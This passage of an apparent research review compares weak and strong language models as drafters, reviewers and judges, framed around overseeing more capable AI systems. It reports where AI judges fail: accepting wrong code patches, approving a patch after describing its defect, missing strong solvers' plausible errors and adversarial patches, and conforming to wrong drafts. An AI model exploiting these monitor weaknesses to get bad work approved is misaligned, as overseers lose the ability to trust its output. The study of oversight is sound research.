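| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | small Qwen | 48% | 22% | 64.8% |
| small Qwen | small Qwen | 58% | 26% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | small Llama | 48% | 50% | 62.8% |
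| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | small Llama | 38% | 54% | 65.5% |
| small Llama | small Llama | 46% | 54% | 69.2% |

In the table's 12 comparisons between a strong guide and a copy of the weak solver, the strong guide led to a lower score in ten, the same score in one and a higher score in one. Wang and colleagues think that complex guidance overloads a weak model, which then ignores or misreads parts of it. In their example, the weak solver has to find the area of a rectangle that is 8 cm long and 3 cm less wide than it is long. It answers 25 instead of 40, despite having a correct three-step plan from a strong guide.

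The idea is plausible, but this experiment is poor evidence for it. The samples are so small that Qwen's fall from 58% to 46% in mathematics is a difference of six problems. More seriously, the mixed pairs' scores appear again in the study's next experiment as the results of weak models working independently with no guidance. If that description is right, the mixed pairs had no strong guide. The two-model set-up may also have hindered every solver, since two copies of GPT-4o solved only 74% of the GSM8K problems, while GPT-4 alone solved 92.9% of such problems in the experiments of Madaan and colleagues.

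Wang and colleagues then adapted the guidance to the solver. A formula uses features such as hedging words and missing logical connectives to score how confused the weak model's answer looks. The strong model responds with a quick check, a conceptual outline or step-by-step instructions. Average scores rose from 45.0% to 64.0% in mathematics, from 36.5% to 43.5% in programming and from 65.0% to 71.6% in routing. Access to a store of earlier successful solutions raised these averages further, to 69.0%, 46.0% and 81.3%.

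Programming gained the least, and adaptive guidance did no better there than telling the weak model to reason step by step. However, the ranking changed in the supplementary experiment, which used solve-review for mathematics and code-check-improve for programming. With guidance and stored solutions, the mathematics score rose from 43.5% to 67.5% and the programming score from 73.0% to 92.0%, the highest of any task. Both experiments used too few problems for either ranking to be reliable.

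The gains could also come from the weak solver's extra attempts and the strong model's checking, as well as from better-fitted advice. In the adaptive procedure, the strong model checks each answer, and the weak one tries again until an answer passes or the rounds run out.

### Who speaks first

The order of two models can matter even when neither can produce a draft alone. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave two models copies of the same six-by-six maze, each with a different half of the squares hidden. The models had to tell each other what they could see and agree on every move. An agreed route that reached the goal scored 1, and routes that ended farther away scored lower.

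OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1-mini together scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did, a difference larger than the margins of error. The difference may come from the opening messages. When o3 began, it defined a coordinate system, stated where the route started and asked for the squares it could not see, whereas GPT-4.1-mini explained only what the symbols meant. When o3 replied to that vaguer opening, it partly copied the style and planned one move at a time.

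Another experiment replaced one of the models partway through the conversation. A single opening message from o3 greatly improved the results of two weak models that did the rest of the task. o3 had seen only half of the maze by then, so it could not have supplied the route. When two weak models started the conversation instead, o3 helped less the longer they had talked before it joined.

This is good evidence that the stronger model should lead in a shared task. But o3 and GPT-4.1-mini scored lower, in either order, than two copies of o3, so it doesn't show that the pair is better than the stronger model. Wang and colleagues suspected that mismatched partners could do worse than matched ones, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1-mini each did better with a copy of itself than with the other. The maze also differs from a review in an important way, because each model had information that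 the other lacked, whereas a reviewer can read the whole task and, if it is able enough, solve it without help.

### Why judging may need less ability than rewriting

A weak reviewer that rewrites answers can easily do more harm than good, as GPT-5.5 did with Opus's programs and the weaker reviewers did in many of Zhang and Shrestha's pairs. A judge needs a different skill, because it can reject an answer by finding one mistake, without knowing how to correct it.

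The arithmetic also favours judging when the solver is strong. Suppose a solver gets 90 of 100 tasks right. The reviewer objects to 9 of those right answers and to 4 of the 10 wrong ones, so it is four times as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a right one. If it replaces the 9 right answers with wrong ones and corrects the other 4, the total falls to

90 + 4 − 9 = 85.

If the weaker model only judges, it accepts 81 right answers and 6 wrong ones, so 93% of the accepted answers are right. The other 13 tasks go back to the solver, which had answered 9 of them correctly. If the solver gets those 9 right again and corrects just one of its 4 mistakes, the total is 81 + 9 + 1 = 91 right answers.

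More generally, let p be the solver's accuracy. A rewriting reviewer raises the total only if

(1 − p) × fix rate > p × break rate.

If a solver is right 90% of the time, revising its answers raises accuracy only when the fix rate is more than nine times the break rate. A judge has a positive verifier gain whenever it accepts a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones, however good the solver is. This makes the accepted answers more accurate than the solver's answers overall, but it doesn't guarantee that the solver will succeed on another attempt. On a problem the solver can never solve, rejection only prevents a wrong answer from being used.

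The difference matters for overseeing AI systems that are more capable than their overseers, because people, or weaker models that people trust, may have to check work they could not have done themselves. Rewriting the work pulls the result towards the overseer's own level of ability. An overseer that only accepts or rejects the work avoids this and can still stop some mistakes, as long as the task is easier to check than to do and the mistakes are visible to a less capable judge.

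### Tasks that are easier to check than to solve

A Sudoku is an example of the first condition. Solving one can take a long search, but anyone can check the rows, columns and boxes of a finished grid. Lu and colleagues tested whether language models benefit from this difference, using nine benchmarks that did not include programming. Verifier gain was larger for school and competition mathematics, Sudoku and 3SAT, a puzzle that asks for true-or-false values satisfying a list of logical conditions. A judge usually cannot check a factual claim without knowing the fact, and the gain was smaller for commonsense questions, specialist science and social science.

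Gains were also largest when the judge came from a different model family than the solver and smallest when a model judged its own answers. The more the judge's own solutions resembled the solver's, the more wrong answers it accepted. Recent reasoning models also had fewer errors left to find when they checked their own work again. The Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions, compared with 1–2% for the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models.

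Still, models that solved more problems themselves brought larger gains when they judged answers from other model families. Lu and colleagues averaged these gains over many solvers, both stronger and weaker than the judge, so the averages do not show how much a weak judge helps a strong solver.

### Strong solvers make mistakes that are harder to catch

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined the second condition, whether a judge can still see a strong solver's mistakes. They had 15 models judge one another's answers to 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 questions on logic, reading and science. They separately measured how often each judge accepted right answers and how often it rejected wrong ones.

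The difficulty of the problem mainly affected how often judges recognised right answers, which they did more often on easy problems. The strength of the solver mainly affected how often they rejected wrong answers, and this share fell sharply as solvers improved. A weak solver may make an obvious arithmetic error, while a strong solver's wrong answer can rest on an argument that looks sound throughout. This is a problem for oversight, because mistakes become harder to catch as the system being judged becomes more capable.

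A strong judge can also make a weak solver better value than it first appears. When GPT-4o removed the answers it judged wrong, the performance gap between Google's Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B shrank by 75.7%, partly because the smaller model's mistakes were easier to catch.

Zhou and colleagues found that on problems of medium difficulty, models that were better at solving were steadily better at judging. The relationship was less regular with strong solvers and on very easy or very hard problems. In those cases, GPT-4o was no more useful as a judge than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, because neither helped much.

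Several weak judges might succeed where one fails. Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du (2025), in *Multi-Agent Verification*, had a solver write 16 answers to each question. Judges built from Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini then approved or rejected every answer. Each judge had its own instructions, such as checking the mathematics, looking for unit errors or testing edge cases. Together the judges acted as a selector, choosing the answer with the most approvals.

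A fair baseline is the solver's most common answer among the same 16, which needs no judges. Each cell below gives the accuracy with judges, then the accuracy of the most common answer.

| Solver | MATH | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 26.0 / 22.0 | 36.7 / 25.7 | 36.0 / 32.0 | 59.0 / 46.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.7 / 61.0 | 59.3 / 55.3 | 43.0 / 36.0 | 75.0 / 62.0 |
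| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.7 / 70.3 | 72.3 / 71.7 | 49.0 / 45.0 | 88.0 / 84.0 |
| GPT-4o | 76.3 / 77.3 | 75.7 / 76.3 | 59.0 / 59.0 | 92.0 / 95.0 |

The judges helped the two small solvers most, especially with programs. Lifshitz and colleagues also present the results as evidence that many weak judges can improve a stronger solver. The row for Gemini 1.5 Pro seems to support this, but GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, was not weaker than Gemini 1.5 Pro on most of these tests. Its most common answers scored higher on MATH (74.7%), GPQA (48.0%) and HumanEval (87.0%). Both judge models were weaker than Gemini 1.5 Pro only on MMLU-Pro, where they added 0.6 points. GPT-4o was stronger than both on all four tests, and the judges never improved on its most common answer. With only 100 to 300 questions per test, the experiments could have missed small benefits, but they show no sign that weak judges helped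 a clearly stronger solver.

*Weaver*, a later system for combining judges, also shows that using several judges can partly make up for their small size. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) reports that models with about 8 billion parameters came within 1.6% of the score that 70-billion-parameter models got when their most common answer was used. However, the small models both wrote and judged the answers, so they were not overseeing a stronger solver.

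### Judging patches that already pass their tests

Code review is a natural use for a judge, because many software teams already require approval before accepting a change. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested three Claude models in this role. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that reviews code this way.

The models reviewed 90 patches that coding agents had written for Django, a Python framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the benchmark's ordinary tests, but by a stricter standard 55 were wrong and 35 were correct. The reviewers could read the whole project, run commands and write their own tests, but they had no internet access and could not see the stricter tests. Each model reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before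 answering.

| Reviewer | Effort | Wrong patches accepted, of 55 | Correct patches rejected, of 35 | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 37 (67%) | 2 (6%) | $0.044 |
| Opus 5.5 | Medium | 26 (47%) | 2 (6%) | $0.095 |
| Opus 5.5 | High | 25 (45%) | 2 (6%) | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 36 (65%) | 2 (6%) | $0.023 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Medium | 33 (60%) | 3 (9%) | $0.027 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | High | 27 (49%) | 3 (9%) | $0.047 |
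| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 43 (78%) | 2 (6%) | $0.002 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Medium | 35 (64%) | 7 (20%) | $0.004 |
| Haiku 5.5 | High | 28 (51%) | 4 (11%) | $0.008 |

Every setting let through at least 45% of the wrong patches. Farrag's reviewers caught nearly all of the planted errors, but the wrong patches here had already passed one set of tests, which had filtered out the obvious failures.

The reviewers did much less harm to correct patches. In most settings they rejected only two to four of the 35, and a rejected patch can still go back to its author. Review like this raises the share of accepted patches that are correct, even though it misses many mistakes. Shen and colleagues estimate that about one in six Django patches that pass the ordinary tests is wrong, so 83.3% are correct before review. At high effort, that share would rise to 91.2% among the patches Opus accepts, 90.3% with Sonnet and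 89.7% with Haiku.

More effort made a bigger difference than a larger model. Going from low to high effort, Haiku caught 15 more wrong patches and Opus 12 more. Nearly all of Opus's improvement came between low and medium effort, whereas Haiku and Sonnet also improved clearly between medium and high. At high effort, Haiku caught only three fewer wrong patches than Opus. The sample is too small to show that Haiku is as good a judge as Opus. Shen and colleagues had also registered their plan in advance for Opus, but not for Haiku or Sonnet.

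Some of the apparent failures may not be real ones, because the stricter tests come from the official fix, which sometimes does more than the bug report asked for. Shen and colleagues used a Claude model to compare the tests with the reports. It classified 32 of the 55 wrong patches as failing a test of something the report did not require, and only six as failing a test of something the report clearly did require. At high effort, Opus and Sonnet each accepted one of those six, and Haiku accepted two. In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the reviewer described the defect but approved the patch anyway. It may have judged, sometimes reasonably, that the defect was outside the scope of the report. No person checked these classifications.

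Remembering the official fix did not make Opus a better judge. In reviews where its memory of the fix seemed to influence the decision, it accepted 71% of the wrong patches, compared with 46% in other reviews. It may have approved patches because they resembled the fix it remembered, but the problems it remembered could also have been harder to review.

The experiment does not directly test how well a weak model judges a stronger solver, because Shen and colleagues did not measure how many of the same bugs the reviewers could fix themselves. The mistakes were also ordinary ones, whereas oversight may have to deal with a system that is trying to get bad work approved. Shen and colleagues cite an earlier test in which a judge's average accuracy at detecting adversarial security patches was only 55.4%.

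## Does the reviewer judge the draft or follow it?

Qwen3-8B solved the prime-counting problem when it worked alone, but repeated Llama-3.1-8B's mistake when it reviewed Llama's draft.

How well a pair of models performs depends on how often the reviewer follows the draft instead of judging it. A reviewer that judges drafts on their merits would keep the right ones and correct the wrong ones when it could solve the problem itself, so the pair would solve most of the problems that either model can solve alone. A reviewer that follows the draft repeats the drafter's errors, even on problems it would have solved correctly alone. Zhang and Shrestha think this is the main reason why review does worse than the stronger model alone. Ning and colleagues' results suggest otherwise for multiple-choice questions, where strong reviewers seemed to solve the question again whatever draft they received.

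### How often the draft wins

Questions that only the reviewer solves when each model works alone are the most telling, because the draft is wrong and the reviewer has shown that it can do better. Averaged over Zhang and Shrestha's pairs, the final answer was right on only 40% of these questions when the stronger model reviewed and on 17% when the weaker one did. The 40% rises to just under half if every question counts equally, because pairs with a wide capability gap have more of these questions and get a larger share of them right. On questions that only the drafter solved alone, the final answer was right 76% of the time when the stronger model reviewed and 85% when the weaker one did.

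When reviewers answered a question correctly alone but incorrectly after reading the draft, they gave the drafter's wrong answer in 53% of cases if the reviewer was the stronger model and 65% if it was the weaker one. Stronger reviewers gave the same answer as the drafter on 42% of all questions when they worked alone and on 58% after reading the draft.

On questions that exactly one of the two models solves when working alone, always taking the stronger model's own answer would be more accurate than review. It would be right about 71% of the time, while the final answer after review was right about 55% of the time when the stronger model reviewed and 67% when the weaker one did.

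Some reviewers resisted wrong drafts much better than others. A stronger reviewer kept 13.8 points more of these answers for every 10 points it was ahead of the drafter. Within a pair, reviewers kept 54% of them when their solo solution was in the shortest quarter and 39% when it was in the longest. They also kept more when they had been more confident alone, but only on one of two measures of confidence. The draft's length and confidence made no detectable difference. These are only correlations, but they suggest that a reviewer follows the draft when it finds the question hard, rather than when the draft looks especially convincing.

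### Reviewing its own answer

The losses may have causes other than reading another model's draft. A model that solved a hard question once might fail on any second attempt, or the instruction to look for errors might make it change answers needlessly. To check this, Zhang and Shrestha gave each reviewer the same instruction but replaced the draft with the reviewer's own solo answer.

In a first run on 1,000 mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B solved 254 that Ministral-8B missed. It kept 253 of those correct answers when it reviewed its own drafts, but only 157 when it reviewed Ministral's. Ministral solved 22 problems that Qwen missed. It kept all 22 correct answers when it reviewed its own drafts. When it reviewed Qwen's, it kept none and gave Qwen's wrong answer on 20.

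A larger run covered 11 combinations of drafter and reviewer. Reviewers kept 99.8% of these right answers in mathematics and 91% in knowledge when they reviewed their own drafts, compared with 65% and 44% when they reviewed the other model's draft. The review instruction alone therefore causes few right answers to be lost.

This control is less good at ruling out that the reviewer's correct answers were shaky, meaning that it might not reach them again. A reviewer that keeps any draft it is given would also pass the self-review test, because the draft there is already right. Running the review with a null draft would show how many answers the reviewer can find a second time without help. However, chance failures can't easily explain why Ministral gave Qwen's exact wrong answer in 20 of 22 cases, since a wrong answer in mathematics could be almost anything.

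### Committing to an answer first

The ordinary instruction is to keep a correct draft, which could lead the reviewer to keep the draft by default. An alternative is to have the reviewer state its own answer before considering the draft.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested this on models that judge answers to grade-school word problems, and derived a limit on how often such a judge can go wrong. If the judge reaches its own answer independently and accepts a candidate only when the two match, it can accept a wrong candidate only by making the same mistake itself. Therefore

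share of wrong answers accepted ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy on those questions.

If Zhou's judge had worked independently of the candidate answer, it would have accepted at most about 7% of the wrong answers. When told to solve the problem again with the candidate in view, it accepted 71.9%, ten times that limit, so its working can't have been independent of the candidate. When it had to commit to an answer first, with the candidate still in view, it accepted only 1.2%.

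Zhang and Shrestha saw no such improvement when they tried the method on four combinations of drafter and reviewer. They dropped the instruction to keep correct drafts and told the reviewer to solve the problem and write down its answer before considering the draft. When only the reviewer had the right answer, it kept that answer 55% of the time, compared with 61% under the ordinary instruction and 96% when reviewers checked their own drafts. The instruction to keep correct drafts therefore does not explain why reviewers follow them.

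The reviewers rarely changed an answer after committing to it. When the committed answer was right and the draft was wrong, the final answer was right in 143 of 144 cases. The harm occurred before they committed, because the whole draft was already in their input while they worked out their answers. Of the 479 committed answers that differed from the reviewer's solo answer, 270 matched the draft. In mathematics the reviewers often skipped the commitment, so this was only a partial test of the method.

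Zhou's problems were easier, which may explain the different results. A judge that can solve nearly every problem has less need to rely on the candidate answer. Zhou's judge also only had to accept or reject an answer, whereas these reviewers had to write a full solution.

Having the reviewer answer in a separate call without the draft would guarantee an independent answer. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, used this design to judge code. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 96 programs per run, and a search repeatedly built on the programs that scored best on visible tests and with the judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Hidden tests showed which programs worked.

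| Task and judging method | Wrong programs with a high score, run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Merging intervals, ordinary judging | 90 of 96 | 93 of 96 |
| Merging intervals, committing first | 0 | 0 |
| Reading durations, ordinary judging | 37 | 41 |
| Reading durations, committing first | 50 | 75 |

In the first task, the winning program merged intervals that do not touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4. Under ordinary judging, Opus found the faulty line and gave it as a reason for a perfect score. Committing to its own answer first solved the problem because Opus's program was correct. In the second task, Opus's own program accepted badly formed durations, so Opus rewarded programs that made the same mistake. According to Gozel, a judge that commits first anchors on its own answer instead of the candidate's.

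Even the success involved some luck, since Opus solved the interval task only once when Gozel separately asked it to three times. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded all three times, and under ordinary judging it gave high scores to only 4 wrong programs out of 96. Ability at the particular task seems to have mattered more than the model's general strength, though only these two tasks gave the method anything to correct.

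### Showing the reviewer both answers

A reviewer might follow the draft because it can't see its own solo answer for comparison. Zhang and Shrestha added a third call in which the reviewer saw both its solo answer and the draft, without being told which was which. The table gives the results for mathematics and knowledge questions that exactly one of the two models had solved alone.

| Method | Stronger model reviews | Weaker model reviews |
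|---|---|---|
| Stronger model's solo answer | 73.2% | 73.2% |
| Ordinary review | 56.4% | 70.8% |
| Both answers shown, reviewer's first | 75.2% | 62.0% |
| Both answers shown, drafter's first | 74.2% | 57.7% |
| Selector | 79.4% | 79.4% |

Reviewers recovered many of their own right answers. Where only the reviewer had been right, the final answer was right 77% or 79% of the time, depending on the order, compared with 42% after an ordinary review. But where only the drafter had been right, the share of right final answers fell from 86% to 60% or 53%, because reviewers also returned to their own wrong answers.

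This helps a stronger reviewer, whose own answer is usually better, and hurts a weaker one. Both would have gained if they had been good at telling right answers from wrong ones. The selector did better than either reviewer, using statistics such as length and token probabilities without evaluating the reasoning in the solutions.

### Thinking for longer

With thinking on, Qwen3-8B rarely followed Llama-3.1-8B's mistakes. Of the 270 questions that only Qwen had answered correctly, it still got 252 right (93%), compared with 77% with thinking off. Its new answer matched Llama's on only 3 of the 18 it got wrong. The other 15 may be ordinary variation, because in this mode the model can answer the same question differently each time.

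The reviewer was more easily misled by Qwen3-32B's drafts, although thinking helped there too. With thinking off, the reviewer alone solved 23 problems that Qwen3-32B missed, but it got 20 of them wrong after reading the draft. With thinking on, it solved 64 such problems and got 21 of them wrong after reading the draft, giving Qwen3-32B's answer on 14 of the 21.

Zhang and Shrestha conclude that a thinking reviewer appears to stop following a weaker drafter but still follows a stronger one. But Qwen3-32B, with thinking off, was the less accurate model in this test. The reviewer may have followed Qwen because its mistakes are more plausible than Llama's or more like the reviewer's own.

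Reasoning also reduced following in other experiments, but did not eliminate it. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), twelve models gave in to a unanimous group of other models 13.3% of the time when they answered directly and 6.7% when they reasoned step by step. With or without reasoning, each model gave in most on the tasks it found hardest.

### Misleading is easier than correcting

Following the draft would do little harm if correct drafts influenced the reviewer as strongly as wrong ones. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) compared the influence of correct and wrong answers. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions, saw the answers of six simulated colleagues and then answered again.

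The models abandoned 15.6% of their right answers when their six colleagues were split, with three right and three choosing different wrong options, and 62.9% when all six chose the same wrong option. Unanimity had a smaller effect when the colleagues were right. The models corrected 32.7% of their wrong answers when the colleagues were split and 51.5% when all six were right.

Part of the difference comes from the questions. A model can be corrected only on questions it got wrong, and those are usually harder. The colleagues also gave no reasons, so a model that had failed a question had only the vote to go on. The averages also hide large differences between models. When six colleagues were wrong, Qwen2.5-7B gave up 95.5% of its right answers and Gemma-2-9B only 18.4%. Gemma also rarely gave up its wrong answers, accepting only 5.0% of the corrections when six colleagues were right.

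A good reviewer needs to reject wrong answers and accept right ones, but most instructions improve one and worsen the other. Qu and colleagues found that asking a model to reflect before finalising its answer cut the share of right answers it abandoned from 63.9% to 41.2%, but also cut the share of wrong answers it corrected from 52.7% to 33.4%. Step-by-step reasoning had a similar drawback.

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, found the same trade-off in 23 larger models. On MMLU, the best earlier method they tested helped models keep 7.9 points more of their right answers but made them accept 15.3 points fewer corrections. Reasoning before answering improved both, by 7.2 and 9.6 points, but only in subjects where a model can usually work out the answer for itself. On graduate science and factual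 recall, it improved one at the expense of the other. A reviewer apparently needs its own evidence about the question to tell a good draft from a bad one.

These experiments used groups, but a reviewer normally reads one draft. In Hussain and Nielbo's tests, a single wrong colleague had a weaker effect, reversing 11.2% of right answers on MMLU and 36.5% on GPQA. Those losses are well below the ones in Zhang and Shrestha's experiment, but the colleague in Hussain and Nielbo's tests only named an option that the researchers had picked arbitrarily.

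A real draft includes reasoning as well as an answer. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), models adopted one colleague's wrong answer 64.4% of the time when they saw only the answer, 78.2% when it came with irrelevant reasoning, and 87.0% when it came with wrong reasoning about the question. The experiment used selected questions, so the increase is more informative than the rates themselves. The increase suggests that a full written solution is harder to resist than a bare answer.

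### When good criticism changes nothing

A reviewer can also judge a draft correctly but have no effect on it. Yang and colleagues compared two ways of organising copies of one model, gpt-oss-120b, on 4,181 olympiad-style mathematics problems. In a pipeline, a reviewer sent comments to a solver, which wrote the next answer. In a group discussion, three copies worked on a shared answer that all three had to approve.

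| Measure | Pipeline | Group discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that pointed to a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Useful criticisms that changed the next answer | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Repair rate after the reviewer's guidance | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| False alarms that left a right answer alone | 92% | 71% |
| Problems finally solved | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The pipeline's reviewer gave more accurate warnings, but the solver usually kept its answer. In one case, the reviewer supplied a corrected answer and the pipeline still submitted the old one. The solver's tendency to keep its answers also protected right answers from false alarms.

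When the solver had to acknowledge each criticism, the share of useful criticisms that changed the answer fell to 17.5%, and the share of problems solved fell to 82.5%. The solver could acknowledge a criticism without changing its answer. Placing the criticism directly in the solver's working text raised the share of problems solved to 86.3%, but only 22.7% of useful criticisms changed the answer, fewer than in the original pipeline. It's therefore unclear whether the improvement came from the solver acting on more of the useful criticisms.

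The two arrangements differ in several ways, including who sees the answer and who must approve it, and neither pairs a strong model with a weak one. Still, the results complicate the idea that reviewers should only comment so that they don't spoil good drafts. A draft can go unchanged because the solver ignores the reviewer, whether or not the reviewer is right.

### Reviewers that discard the draft

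Ning and colleagues give an example in which a weak drafter started from a false premise and the reviewer reached the right answer by a different route. Their totals suggest that this was common. On GPQA, Gemini Flash fixed 110 of GPT-4o-mini's 132 wrong drafts. Gemini Flash's solo score implies that it could solve at least 112 of those 132 questions without a draft, so it must have given up its own right answers at a far lower rate than Zhang and Shrestha's reviewers did.

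Three differences between the experiments help reconcile their results. The capability gap here was 57 points, wider than any in Zhang and Shrestha's experiment, and they also found that reviewers resist the draft better when they are further ahead of the drafter. Gemini Flash is a reasoning model, whereas nearly all of Zhang and Shrestha's reviewers had thinking turned off. GPT-4o-mini's drafts contained only two short reasons and a letter, so there was little argument for the reviewer to follow.

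But a reviewer can discard drafts without judging them. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5-mini overwrote most of the correct drafts it received. A reviewer that always solves the question again can't be misled by the drafter or benefit from its work.

The commercial models that Bui and Mai tested don't clearly fit either description. Of the two equally accurate reviewers, Haiku-4-5 would have scored higher by either copying every draft or ignoring them all. GPT-5.4-mini beat both of those strategies, so it may have judged some of the drafts, although its ten-question gain over its solo score could be luck. With drafts from GPT-5.4-nano, the best of three reviewers reached 78.0%, below the 80.3% that two of them scored alone. Bui and Mai caution that their reviewers received a different instruction as well as a draft, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reading the draft.

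### A test that could settle it

Nobody has yet run the full set of controls on the strongest current reasoning models. Such a test would repeat the same review with four different inputs: the other model's draft, the reviewer's own answer, a null draft, and an answer the reviewer had committed to in a separate call. If reviewers get questions wrong that they solve correctly alone, and do so about as often with a null draft as with a real wrong one, the errors come from unreliable solving. If they make many more of these errors with the real draft and repeat its mistake, they are following it. Each model should also answer every question alone several times, so that one lucky attempt doesn't count as knowledge.

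The questions would have to be hard enough for the models to disagree. When Zhang and Shrestha turned thinking on for both models in a pair, the problems became so easy that the reviewer had the right answer and the drafter didn't in only 48 cases across six combinations. The reviewers kept their right answer in 24 of those cases, which looks as if they were following the draft, but with so few cases the true share of right answers kept could be from about 36% to 64%.

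Narrowing that range to 5 points either way would take about 400 such answers. If the reviewer alone is right on one question in ten, that means a test of about 4,000 questions, roughly twenty times the size of GPQA Diamond.

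## Does code respond differently from structured reasoning?

Wang and colleagues concluded from their main experiments that structured reasoning, which for them includes mathematics and route planning, benefits more from a strong model's guidance than programming does. Their supplementary experiment, which used solve-review and code-check-improve, doesn't clearly support this. The mathematics score rose by 24 points and the programming score by 19, but programming started much higher, so guidance removed 70% of the failures in programming and only 42% in mathematics. Each task also had its own procedure, which could account for any difference.

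Zhang and Shrestha offer a better comparison because they used one procedure, with closely matched instructions for solving and reviewing, on 12 pairs of models in each of their four domains.

### One procedure in four domains

All figures in the table are percentage points. The average gaps are computed from the accuracies that Zhang and Shrestha give for each pair.

| Domain | Average capability gap | Stronger reviews: gain over the drafter | Stronger reviews: gain over the stronger model | Weaker reviews: gain over the stronger model |
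|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 14.8 | +10.3 | −4.5 | −1.3 |
| Knowledge | 10.9 | +9.2 | −1.7 | +0.1 |
| Reasoning | 10.7 | +8.0 | −2.7 | −1.1 |
| Code | 6.2 | +2.7 | −3.5 | −4.0 |

Judged by the gain over the drafter, a strong reviewer seems to be nearly four times as useful in mathematics as in code. This is misleading, because the gain over the drafter includes the capability gap, and the gap was much smaller in code:

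- mathematics: 14.8 − 4.5 = 10.3
- code: 6.2 − 3.5 = 2.7

The models' solve rates varied less on the programming tasks (24.6% to 43.9%) than in mathematics (39.6% to 85.1%). Having the stronger model review the weaker model's draft gave worse results than using the stronger model alone, but the loss was slightly smaller in code than in mathematics.

Even that small advantage may come from differences in the average gap between domains. Across all the pairs, a stronger reviewer's result fell by 1.8 points, relative to its solo score, for every additional 10 points of gap. If each domain had the same average gap, this trend would put code at about −4.3 and mathematics at about −3.8. The 95% interval for code alone is more than two points wide, so those figures are too close to rank. These results are not good evidence that strong reviewers do worse with code than with mathematics.

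Weaker reviewers, by contrast, lowered the stronger model's score by 4.0 points in code, with an interval from 3.2 to 4.8, and by no more than 1.3 points on average elsewhere. Eight of the 12 weaker reviewers did significant harm in code and none helped, while in knowledge five of the 12 beat the stronger model. The small gap in code can't explain the greater harm there, since weaker reviewers usually did less harm when the gap was small.

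In mathematics, knowledge and reasoning, final answers were 1.6 to 3.2 points more accurate when the stronger model drafted and the weaker one reviewed than in the reverse order. In code, they were half a point worse. Ning and colleagues found that the stronger model was the better reviewer for both multiple-choice questions and code, but their pairs included models much further apart in strength, and their strong reviewers seldom followed the drafts on multiple-choice questions.

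### What reviewers do with right answers

Zhang and Shrestha also published, for each domain, the share of questions on which each model was right alone and the final answer was right. Dividing these shares gives the rate at which reviewers kept or broke right answers. For example, on 13.9% of code questions, the stronger reviewer was right working alone and the drafter was wrong. The reviewer was still right after reading the draft on 29% of these questions, or 4.0% of all code questions.

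| Computed from the pooled shares | Mathematics | Knowledge | Reasoning | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger reviewer keeps a right answer that the drafter missed | 47% | 52% | 52% | 29% |
| Weaker reviewer breaks a right answer that only the drafter had | 8% | 13% | 13% | 25% |
| Stronger reviewer breaks a draft when both models were right alone | 2% | 5% | 5% | 9% |
| Weaker reviewer breaks a draft when both models were right alone | 2% | 3% | 4% | 12% |

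Code is the worst domain in every row. These rates pool the questions from all 12 pairs, so they have no confidence intervals, and pairs with wide gaps weigh more heavily in the first two rows.

The capability gap between reviewer and drafter explains part of the variation in the first row. Stronger reviewers kept about 14 points more of their right answers for every 10 points they were ahead of the drafter. The gap was 8.6 points smaller in code than in mathematics, which would explain about 12 of the 18 points between code (29%) and mathematics (47%). Differences in the capability gap would explain only six or seven of the 23 points between code and the two multiple-choice domains.

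The second row is harder to explain this way. Across all four domains, weaker reviewers kept 87% of the answers that only the drafter had right when the gap was at least 14 points, and 84% when it was smaller. If the gap has so little effect, it can't explain why weaker reviewers broke two or three times as many of these answers in code.

Anchoring can't explain the last two rows. Both models had solved these questions alone and the draft was right, so a reviewer that followed the draft would have kept it. Reviewers of code gave up their own right answers more often when the draft was wrong, which a stronger tendency to follow drafts would explain. But they also made more correct drafts wrong, which that tendency would have prevented.

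Perhaps the models' correct answers in code were less reliable to begin with. Every model solved fewer than half of the programming tasks, and a model that barely solves a problem may fail on a second attempt whatever draft it reads. Zhang and Shrestha tested self-review only in mathematics and knowledge, so they have no control for this in code. The closest substitute is from Xiang and colleagues, whose reviewers also checked their own programs. Claude Opus 4.7 kept 103 of its 106 correct programs (97%) and GPT-5.5 kept 77 of 83 (93%). This is a little worse than the 99.8% that Zhang and Shrestha's reviewers kept in mathematics, but Opus and GPT-5.5 are much stronger models, and a reviewer can keep a correct answer just by leaving the draft unchanged.

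Reviewers also follow the drafter when the task is code. Zhang and Shrestha's reviewers never wrote exactly the same program as the drafter when they worked alone, but after reading the draft they returned a program identical to it on 21% of the tasks.

### Three studies of code that disagree

These results suggest that a weaker model's program gives a strong reviewer nothing useful, but Ning and colleagues' results on LiveCodeBench seem to show that it can help.

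| Study | Drafter → reviewer | Reviewer alone | After review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ning and colleagues | Flash Lite → GPT-5-mini | 61.1% | 83.9% | +22.8 |
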